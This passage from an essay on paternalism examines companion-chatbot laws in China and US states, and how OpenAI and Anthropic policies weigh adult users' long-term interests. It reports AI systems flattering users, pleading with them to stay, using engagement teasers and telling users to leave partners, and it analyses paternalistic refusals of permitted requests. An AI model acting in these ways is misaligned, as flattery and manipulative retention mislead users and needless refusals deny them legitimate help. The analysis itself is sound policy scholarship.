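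English accounts differ on whether article 8 forbids inducing dependence by itself. Just Security treats inducing dependence and damaging relationships as separate violations. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins them with "and", as the Japanese translation does. If a violation requires both, a company that made a woman dependent on its chatbot would not break article 8 unless it also damaged her relationships. It would break article 10 only if it had aimed to make her dependent.

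Other duties apply whatever the company intended. A provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must remind the user prominently that she is talking to an AI. Another reminder is required after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins describe it as a measure for dependent users, but in the full translation it is in a separate sentence and covers anyone who uses the service for that long. Providers must also let users leave easily, and may not prolong the conversation when someone asks to stop. The pleas to stay that Chen and Hiniker's interviewees received from their companions would probably break this rule.

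If a user seems about to harm herself, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and contact her guardian or emergency contact. Minors are not allowed to have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services.

Fines reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations, or 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which would hurt a company the size of ByteDance much more than a fine.

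### What American states require

California's governor signed the state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. The law (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Earlier in 2025, New York passed a law with similar duties towards all users.

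New York's second law, S9051-B, goes much further but covers only minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not tell a child that it has feelings, claim to have a personal relationship with them, flatter them or encourage them to keep their conversations secret. It may not use personal information that the child gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session, so it could hardly become a companion in the usual sense. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

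Operators may provide the same features to adults once they have checked the users' ages. S9051-B would therefore not stop a company from offering a verified adult a companion that urged her to isolate herself from other people, though other laws might.

| Law | Duties to users of any age | Additional rules for minors |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | Dependence warnings, two-hour reminders, easy exit, intervention in a crisis | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14; a restricted mode |
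| California's SB 243 | Disclosure where users might be misled; suicide protocol | Break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual content |
| New York's 2025 law | Reminders that the chatbot is a computer; suicide protocol | None |
| New York's S9051-B | Age check before access to twelve features | No access to the twelve features |

The other states mostly follow California. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve laws, not including S9051-B. All twelve require disclosure and a protocol for suicidal users. Ten add protections for minors, generally including measures against emotional manipulation and against rewards that keep them online. A company in such a state may have to stop awarding points to minors for staying longer but can still do so for adults. Washington's law, unusually, forbids chatbots from claiming to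 be human to users of any age.

One American bill, from the Virginia senate, came closer to the Chinese approach. It would have required large operators to identify users of any age who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risks to them, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the state legislature's technology commission. The legislature sent the bill to the commission for study instead of passing it.

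Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, though the House had approved a bill that would require break reminders for minors after three hours. A Senate committee had approved a version of another bill, the GUARD Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026). As introduced, that bill would ban minors from using AI companions and make companies verify users' ages. In September, California's governor signed another law, which requires developers to assess chatbots' risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

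The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects adults, but it would not apply to a companion that made someone dependent without manipulating her.

### How California's bill lost its protections for adults

SB 243 and S9051-B contain no findings that explain why legislators passed them. The reasons appear only in sponsors' statements, committee papers and press releases, and the history of SB 243 shows how much such reasons can come to differ from the law itself.

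The July 2025 version of California's SB 243 would have protected users of all ages from addictive design. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators would have had to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use the service more. Everyone would have been reminded every three hours that the chatbot was not human. In the California State Senate's *Letter to Colleague SB 243* (2025), dated 27 August, the bill's sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, was still telling colleagues that it would prevent "addictive engagement patterns".

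By 4 September, the rule about rewards had gone, even for children, and the three-hour reminders applied only to users the operator knew were minors. But Padilla's published argument stayed the same. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), dated a week later, quotes the July statement that experts consider companion chatbots "uniquely addictive".

The amendments do not show that legislators thought adults needed no protection, because a sponsor who worried about adults would still have had good reason to talk about children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that the rule on rewards restricted speech and that courts would therefore require a compelling reason for it. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what adults could experience. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on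 minors because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety. *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also emphasises bargaining with the technology industry.

The reasons lawmakers state are therefore better evidence of what they expected colleagues, voters and courts to accept than of everything they believed. They are even weaker evidence about chatbots. Padilla's appeal to experts does not establish that companion chatbots are uniquely addictive, and JCOTS recommends legislation but concedes there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population.

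### Children and the adults they will become

The most common reason given for these laws is that children are immature. When she signed S9051-B, Hochul said that no company should be "peddling chatbots to kids" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, wanted to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family says ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Mill's rule allows such protection for children, but their immaturity is not a reason to restrict adults.

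Supporters of the New York law also came close to appealing to a later self. The president of the state's teachers' union said children deserve the chance to "learn, grow and build real human connections". A twelve-year-old has an interest in the sort of adult she will be able to become. Feinberg's argument for keeping a child's options open rests on the same interest, though he would not extend it to adults.

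None of the Chinese measures, SB 243 or S9051-B mentions an adult user's older self. The nearest thing in California is a remark in the Assembly committee's paper that chatbots flatter people because developers train them to favour pleasant short-term interactions over "long-term well-being". The remark compares two times in a person's life, but it does not imply that a person at sixty has a claim against the same person at thirty, and someone who believed that a person has the same interests throughout life could agree with it.

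### Deception and manipulation

Deception is the reason that extends most easily to adults, because Mill protected only undeceived consent. It is also the main claim in the lawsuits about adults. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that the company had led ordinary consumers to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise. Pennsylvania's medical board sued the maker of Character.AI over a chatbot called Emilie that presented itself as a psychiatrist. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. By contrast, Kentucky's suit against Character.AI's maker concerns minors, and the state complains of addictive design. These complaints are unproven allegations, but they indicate which arguments government lawyers think will succeed.

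A rule that chatbots must disclose that they are machines protects only people who would otherwise think they were human. The user of a companion chatbot already knows that she is talking to a machine. The Congressional Research Service describes an experiment in which chatbots used tactics to keep people from leaving after they had said goodbye. These people kept talking for longer than people whose chatbots didn't use the tactics, and nothing suggests that they thought the chatbots were human.

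It is harder to say when persuasion becomes manipulation. A friend and a chatbot may both say "don't go yet" to prolong a conversation. The friend gives a real reason to stay, which is that he would enjoy the company. If a company has its chatbot use the same words because they increase the time people spend online, the implied reason may be false. A rule against such pleas protects adults from being misled about why they should stay, much as a rule against false advertising protects them from being misled about a product.

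### Crisis, dependence and other people

All twelve state laws in the comparison by Tobey and colleagues require crisis protocols for adults as well as children. This is weak paternalism, since a suicidal person may be temporarily unable to weigh a decision she could never reverse. The usual American remedy is also very mild, because someone given a helpline number is free to ignore it.

The Chinese remedy is stronger. If a woman confides suicidal thoughts to a companion chatbot, it may alert her emergency contact. Had she chosen to give the contact for this purpose, she would have been binding herself in advance, as Ulysses did. But providers must require this sort of information at registration, so the fact that she gave it is weak evidence of what she wants. She may also confide less once she knows about the rule, so that nobody learns she is in danger.

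The article's reference to serious financial loss could in principle cover someone like the saver, if he discussed his trust with a companion chatbot. But the rule seems better suited to fraud, and applying it to him would be strange because his money is going where he wants.

Only China's measures treat emotional dependence in adults as something to prevent even when nobody is in crisis. But in article 6 of the same measures, the Chinese government encourages companies to develop companionship for the elderly, so it does not object to emotional support from chatbots as such. Dependence must therefore mean more than finding comfort in a chatbot and missing it when it is gone, since people feel the same way about their spouses.

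Dependence could harm a competent adult in three ways. She may be unable to stop when she wants to, in which case weak paternalism already gives a reason to help her. She may lose friendships, but some adults will calmly prefer the chatbot, and a regulator who overrules them is deciding how they should live. She may also suffer if the company withdraws the service. Article 20 requires advance notice of withdrawal where possible, but sets no minimum period.

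Xin and colleagues argue that this way of sorting adults into the competent and the impaired doesn't fit how companion chatbots work. American law assumes a "rational actor" who can protect herself once informed. On their account, a companion weakens her judgement gradually, so an early disclosure can't protect her months later. They recommend continuing protection, including "protective friction", obstacles that slow people down at risky moments.

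Their argument is persuasive about timing. Consent that was sound in January may count for less in June, so it would make sense to ask users again, much as Ten would make a servant's contract renewable. But the argument does not show that most regular users have lost their judgement by June. Few people in Suh and colleagues' follow-up scored high for problematic use. A rule under which all users are asked to reconsider would fit that finding better than one based on the assumption that none of them can.

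Chinese regulators also give social reasons. Xin Yanyan, that report's lead author, contrasts the two countries in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). American law mostly leaves users to decide how close to become to a chatbot and to live with the consequences, while the draft Chinese rules treated users as vulnerable members of a network of relationships. Article 8's reference to damaged relationships fits this description. For Mill, however, the companion user's friends have no right to her evenings. If she had children and neglected them, she would wrong them, but the law could deal with the neglect whatever its cause.

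Some chatbots endanger other people more directly. The California committee cites an allegation that a companion chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm a parent who had tried to limit the teenager's time with it. Several states require operators to respond to threats of violence against others, and such rules can be justified without paternalism.

### The keeper of the gambling-house

Nearly all these laws restrict companies, not users. In *On Liberty*, Mill considered whether that makes such laws any less paternalistic when he asked if the law should let someone keep a gambling-house, given that it must let people gamble.

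In favour of the gambling-house keeper, Mill observes that a permissible act does not become criminal when someone makes a living from it. If society may only try to dissuade gamblers, the keeper should be as free to persuade them. The opposing argument is that the state may at least treat it as an open question whether gambling is bad for people, and can then reasonably exclude advisers with a financial interest in the answer, so that people decide "as free as possible from the arts of persons who stimulate their inclinations". Mill finds considerable force in this argument but declines to say whether it justifies the "moral anomaly" of punishing the keeper while the gambler goes free.

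Mill's argument against the keeper of a gambling house does not apply to private gambling, so people could still play at home or in a club they paid for themselves. Some Chinese users have rebuilt their lost chatbot companions on their own computers, where no company gains if they stay up late. A law based on Mill's argument would not restrict these users.

Whether a company profits from excessive use depends on how it charges. Xin and colleagues maintain that companions prolong conversations to sell subscriptions, collect data and attract advertising. A company paid by advertisers earns more the longer a user talks. But a company that charges a fixed monthly fee has to pay for the computing, so a subscriber who talks for four hours a night costs it more than one who talks for ten minutes. It profits if she cannot bring herself to cancel. Regulators might therefore watch for pleas to stay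 when users try to cancel as closely as they watch hours of use.

Gerald Dworkin used the term "impure paternalism" for restricting one group of people for the good of another, as when the state stops companies from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers. Such a law can also restrict the customer, though less obviously. Mill thought laws against selling alcohol violated the drinker's liberty, not the seller's, because a state that deliberately makes wine unobtainable might as well forbid people to drink it.

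A well-informed adult loses nothing under China's rule on leaving a conversation, because it only makes the company respect her decision to go. If legislators banned unpredictable rewards, she might lose something she enjoyed, as some people enjoy slot machines, but she could still talk to the chatbot for as long as she liked. Closing a persona service takes away the thing she wants. If a government ordered that for users' own good, it would be paternalism towards them even if only the company received the order. China's measures did not require it for adults, so the companies that closed their personas to everyone did more than they had to.

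Mill's argument about the keeper also helps to explain why legislators have not needed the idea that a user's later self is a different person. If a company deliberately makes a woman dependent without her informed consent, it harms her, and the harm principle applies even if she remains the same person. The idea would matter only if she understood the risk and accepted it.

One clause of S9051-B resembles Mill's treatment of slavery contracts. If a company's terms of service require users to waive its liability under the law, courts must treat the waiver as void. Legislators could write a similar clause for adults harmed by addictive design. A woman could still use her companion chatbot, but if she agreed at thirty not to sue, the company could not hold her to that agreement at forty. The clause would protect her later self, and the only power she would lose now is the power to waive her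 right to sue.

### Objections to the laws

S9051-B is meant to protect children, but it also burdens adults. It covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, except for narrow business and technical tools, so it applies to general assistants as well as companions. Because the bill lists flattery as an unsafe feature, an assistant will legally need to check the novelist's age before flattering her about her book if she lives in New York.

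Age checks can expose people to embarrassment or worse, because they may link someone's identity to intimate conversations. The law tries to limit this by requiring operators to delete the information after the check and to offer at least one method that does not rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Mill accepted a greater intrusion for poisons. He would let the state require sellers to record each buyer's name, address and purpose, because the record would hinder criminals without stopping honest buyers. The comparison supports age checks only if they work as well as a poison register would. Just Security reports that minors in China, where apps can verify users against national identity numbers, get round the system by registering with an adult's details.

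Business groups object that such laws reach too far. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) argued that an earlier version of the New York bill would deprive minors of useful educational and research tools. Critics also say the wording is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Levy, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A tutor that tells a discouraged pupil she is doing well might be flattering her, and with $25,000 at stake for each violation, a company may decide its tutor should never encourage anyone.

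The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin raise similar concerns in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026). They criticise the measures' definitions and crude way of identifying vulnerable people, and would take mental condition into account. At present, a healthy woman of seventy is in a specially protected group, while a severely depressed man of thirty is not.

Defenders of broad wording can reply that companies easily evade precise rules. If a law bans only points and badges, a company can make the companion sulk instead. Courts have long applied vague standards such as reasonable care, and their decisions gradually clarify what those standards require. Regulators can also issue detailed rules, as Colorado's attorney general proposed to do in August 2026. Until they do, companies have to guess what a broad law bans, and cautious ones may remove features that legislators never meant to ban.

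Some opponents would wait for better evidence. JCOTS responds that with social media, voluntary commitments often failed and companies kept their data from researchers. It quotes the researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who argue that corporations have exploited the difficulty of reaching scientific answers "to delay accountability". Public health officials often act on a suspected danger before anyone has proved it, for similar reasons. The argument is strongest for measures that are easy to reverse, such as a pop-up reminder, which a government can withdraw if it turns out to be useless. A companion is hard to restore after its company has deleted it.

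Product liability is a way to act without restricting users in advance. A man who buys a ladder accepts the risk of falling off it, but not the risk that a badly made rung will break. Lawyers can similarly argue that an adult who chose to use a companion chatbot did not accept a design that made it needlessly hard to leave. JCOTS reports that Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design in a California lawsuit. According to the California State Senate, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager who killed himself after forming a relationship with a chatbot, alleged that Character.AI's maker had used addictive features to draw him in.

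Such suits require proof that the design caused the harm, and a court decides them only after someone has been hurt. They would also be difficult for the companion user, who has lost sleep and some friendships, because a jury could not easily put a price on those losses.

Reminders are the most common remedy and perhaps the weakest. If the companion user talks nonstop from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m., she gets one reminder under the Chinese rule, at 1 a.m. Under California's she gets none, because she is an adult. Virginia considered bills that would have required the chatbot to remind her every half hour. The California committee reports that the average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the service, so someone who spread that time over several sessions would never see a two-hour reminder.

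Reminders that a companion is artificial may also do harm. A widower who talks to a chatbot because nobody else is awake already knows it is artificial, and being told again may only make him feel more alone. The warning-banner experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that such messages change behaviour, though those banners concerned flattery. A reminder of the time is less likely to hurt him, and he may have lost track of it.

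None of these laws requires companies to let adults set their own limits. China requires providers to offer time limits only in the mode for minors. JCOTS recommends settings that accommodate users' preferences. A legislature could follow that advice by requiring every companion service to offer a nightly cut-off that the user chooses and cannot cancel until morning. The companion user could then set her cut-off for eleven, and the widower could leave his switched off.

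## What AI developers tell their models about a user's long-term good

Where the law sets no rule, the company that builds an assistant decides how far the assistant should look after an adult's future. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their models should behave, and Google also publishes guidelines.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude dates from January 2026. OpenAI revises its Model Spec more often. The October 2025 edition added a rule about users' ties to other people (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026 both added guidance about teenagers. The notes mention no change in either revision to the adult rules on relationships or long-term goals. OpenAI has also made smaller edits, so some of the 2025 wording may have changed since.

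### What a user would endorse on reflection

Askell and colleagues accept reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude should just write it. If she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

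This test gives more weight to a user's reflective judgement than to her hasty one, but not necessarily more weight to her later judgement than to her earlier one. A woman of 25 might think carefully about her companion chatbot and approve of it, then come to value different things and regret it at 40. The test also becomes less reliable the longer a habit lasts, because the habit may shape what she would endorse. Her opinion in the first month may therefore be better evidence than her opinion after two years.

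Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, if a conversation seems to conflict with the user's goals, the assistant should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. In one example, a man who is angry about missed promotions asks for a resignation letter because he is quitting tomorrow. He has previously told the assistant that he is saving for a home and wants a stable income. OpenAI wants the assistant to point out the conflict before drafting anything, and classes writing the letter straight away as a violation.

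The assistant in this example protects the man's future by relying on what he said in the past. That works if he has lost his temper, but not if he has given up the idea of buying a home, and the assistant could find out which with a one-sentence question.

Another of OpenAI's rules favours the present user. When two messages from the same person conflict, the later one normally replaces the earlier one. Read literally, this would let the companion user cancel her Sunday limit at midnight on Wednesday. But OpenAI also tells the assistant to consider the purpose of an instruction, and she set the limit for nights like this one, so either reading is defensible.

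### Risky choices

Both companies want their assistants to help adults who take risks with their own lives. If a user plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Askell and colleagues want Claude to express concern and accept that the decision is the user's. They give less weight to a harm if the user has consented to it and more if it is irreversible. The saver's trust is both consensual and irreversible, and they offer no formula for weighing consent against irreversibility.

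OpenAI's 2025 edition is more definite. It tells the assistant never to refuse a request unless a rule requires it. On legal and financial matters, the assistant should provide information and suggest a professional instead of giving definitive advice. So the saver would probably get help with his trust and a recommendation to see a solicitor.

OpenAI makes an exception for people whose judgement seems impaired. In one example, a user who has not slept for two nights and feels close to "universal truths" asks for flights to Iceland for the next day. The assistant should encourage the user to rest and talk to someone they trust, and should not search for flights. This is weak paternalism, and Mill would probably have counted this user among those too excited to reflect.

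### Rules that users can switch off

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation. A user can switch off a user-level rule by explicitly asking, and even a hint can override a guideline.

The root-level rule about real-world ties bars the assistant from taking part in any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. So if the model follows the rule, an adult who understands the risk and wants such a companion anyway cannot get one from ChatGPT. The rules against flattery and lying are at the user level, so the novelist could in principle switch them off by asking for praise. The advice to mention long-term goals is only a guideline.

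One could defend this ranking by appealing to users' later selves, though OpenAI doesn't explain it that way. A novelist who asked for flattery on Monday can ask for a frank opinion on Tuesday, but someone who has lost the desire for human company is unlikely to ask an assistant to restore it.

Neither company wants its assistant to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. But Askell and colleagues don't count it as lying if a user asks Claude to play a role or say something false, because both know Claude doesn't mean it. Claude could therefore write the novelist an extravagant toast, but this reasoning would no longer apply if she began to take the toast as Claude's real opinion.

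### Break reminders and published rates

In August 2025, OpenAI began reminding ChatGPT users to take a break during long sessions. Users can dismiss the reminder with a click. In October, OpenAI updated the default model, GPT-5, to discourage emotional reliance. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI uses that term for signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The company reported that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

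A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If 10 in 100 responses had been unsatisfactory, between 2 and 3.5 would remain. OpenAI also reported that in more than 1,000 conversations involving emotional reliance, the new model behaved as intended 97% of the time and the previous one 50%. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so neither figure measures how often the models behave as intended in ordinary use.

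OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The company defined and counted these signs itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the responses they graded. The results describe what the model wrote and don't show whether any user slept more or called a friend.

Adults get less help limiting their use than teenagers do. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version with features for healthy use and additional parental controls. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if it estimates they are under 18. Parents have been able to block ChatGPT during chosen hours since 2025. OpenAI does not appear to offer adults the same lock for themselves, so the companion user would have to rely on her phone's time limits, which she can easily override.

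### When models break the rules

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision that instructed models not to be sycophantic. The rule did not prevent OpenAI from releasing an update to GPT-4o two months later that it had to withdraw for flattering users.

Some failures are smaller, such as ending an answer with a teaser like "You'll never believe…". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI doesn't aim to increase time online that brings users no benefit, and in the same month the company adjusted a model to produce fewer of these teasers. OpenAI presented the change as an improvement in tone. The teasers may have been an accident of training, but they still give people a reason to keep talking when they might have stopped.

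Anthropic's record is mixed as well, since Claude has flattered some users and told others to leave their partners after hearing only one side. Both companies admit their models fall short. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the constitution a crucial part of training but concedes that Claude may not always live up to it.

Outsiders can also test whether models follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts, collected responses from 16 models and had language models judge them. It also checked whether each developer's rules, its model's answers and its model's verdicts on those answers were consistent. An inconsistency reveals a problem, though sometimes the problem is a badly worded rule. Consistency is weaker evidence that a model complies, because the model may overlook faults in its own answers when it judges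 them. Tests of single responses also can't detect dependence that develops over months of individually harmless conversations.

A published policy is useful evidence of what a company intends, and it gives users and courts a standard to hold the company to. OpenAI's rules forbid encouraging isolation, for example, so if its chatbot begged users to stay, the company could hardly call that a harmless matter of style. But only tests and records of use can show how often a model follows the policy, or which rule it follows when two conflict.

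### Shiffrin on refusing to help

A single assistant that declines a request leaves the user free to go elsewhere, so it does not interfere with liberty as Mill understood it. The refusal might still be paternalistic. *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), by the American legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, examines whether refusing to help can be paternalistic and defends courts that refuse to enforce extremely unfair contracts.

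In a well-known American case, a shop sold furniture on credit under terms that let it repossess everything a customer was still paying for if she missed one payment. Critics consider it paternalistic for a court to refuse to enforce such terms, since the customer agreed to them. Shiffrin replies that the court may have a reason of its own, because a community can decline to help one person exploit another without thinking the victim is a poor judge of her own interests.

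Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on its motive. For Shiffrin, people act paternalistically when they substitute their judgement for someone else's, on a matter within that person's control, because they think their own judgement is better. A man who won't help a friend put up shelves because he thinks the friend relies too much on others is being paternalistic, although the friend can still put them up himself. By the same reasoning, an assistant would be paternalistic if it withheld code to make a user learn programming when the user had never asked to learn.

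Shiffrin's defence fits the furniture case better than the saver's, because the shop is exploiting its customer and nobody is exploiting the saver. If the saver's self at seventy counts as another party, an assistant could decline to help him harm that party, as the court declines to help the shop harm its customer. If he is the same person throughout, a refusal for his own good implies that he has misjudged his interests, and Shiffrin would call that paternalistic. So whether a refusal is paternalistic can depend on whether later selves count as other parties, even when nobody is using force.

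An assistant may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the user's good. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a conscientious objector, and a company may have its assistant refuse for fear of a lawsuit. Neither motive is paternalistic, but the saver doesn't get his deed in either case.

This is why critics look at the effect of a refusal as well as the motive. Suppose ten solicitors each have an even chance of refusing the saver's trust, and they decide independently. The chance that all ten refuse is 1 in 1,024. If he tries ten apps that run on the same model, and the model treats the request the same way each time, the chance that all ten refuse is 1 in 2. Human advisers disagree, so a person whom one adviser refuses on principle may find another who will help.

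Shiffrin could answer that courts are a monopoly too, and she still lets them refuse. But courts refuse in public and give reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal, while an assistant may turn down thousands of people in private. OpenAI expects AI to become as basic to society as the infrastructure of the internet, so it limits root-level rules to those it considers necessary for everyone. The same reasoning supports reserving refusals for serious harms and telling people where else they can go.

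### Warning, delaying, asking again and refusing

Instead of refusing, an assistant can warn the user, suggest a delay, or help now and ask again later. Asking again is the only option that consults the later self directly, but it is useful only while the user can still change the decision. The table gives the most defensible form of each response for the three users.

| Response | Companion user | Saver | Novelist |
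|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Mention the time | Point out that he could not withdraw money if he fell ill | Say once that she may want a frank reading first |
| Delay | Apply the cut-off she chose | Suggest a solicitor's review before he signs | Draft the letter but suggest holding it until someone has read the book |
| Ask again | Check each month whether the cut-off still suits her | Confirm just before he signs | Ask in the morning whether to send the letter |
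| Refuse | Decline to plead with her to stay or to discourage her from seeing friends | At most, decline to draft a trust with no emergency release | Decline to present false praise as a real opinion |

Asking the companion user again about her choice works best, because she makes it every night and learns more each month about how the habit affects her. A warning about the time is harmless but tells her little she doesn't already know. Refusing to talk to her might only send her to another chatbot, perhaps one that pleads with her to stay.

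The saver needs the warning before he signs, because afterwards he can't act on it. He has already considered the trust for months, so waiting another week would help little unless he used it to get advice. Refusing is hardest to justify in his case, since he is informed and unhurried. If an assistant declines to draft a trust with no emergency release, it should say so openly and offer to draft one with a release.

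The novelist has only until morning. The assistant would achieve little by withholding the letter, because she can write one herself in ten minutes. If she asks the assistant to email the letter to her employer at nine, the assistant can check with her once before sending it, as OpenAI's rules recommend for actions that are hard to undo. If she says yes, the assistant should send it.
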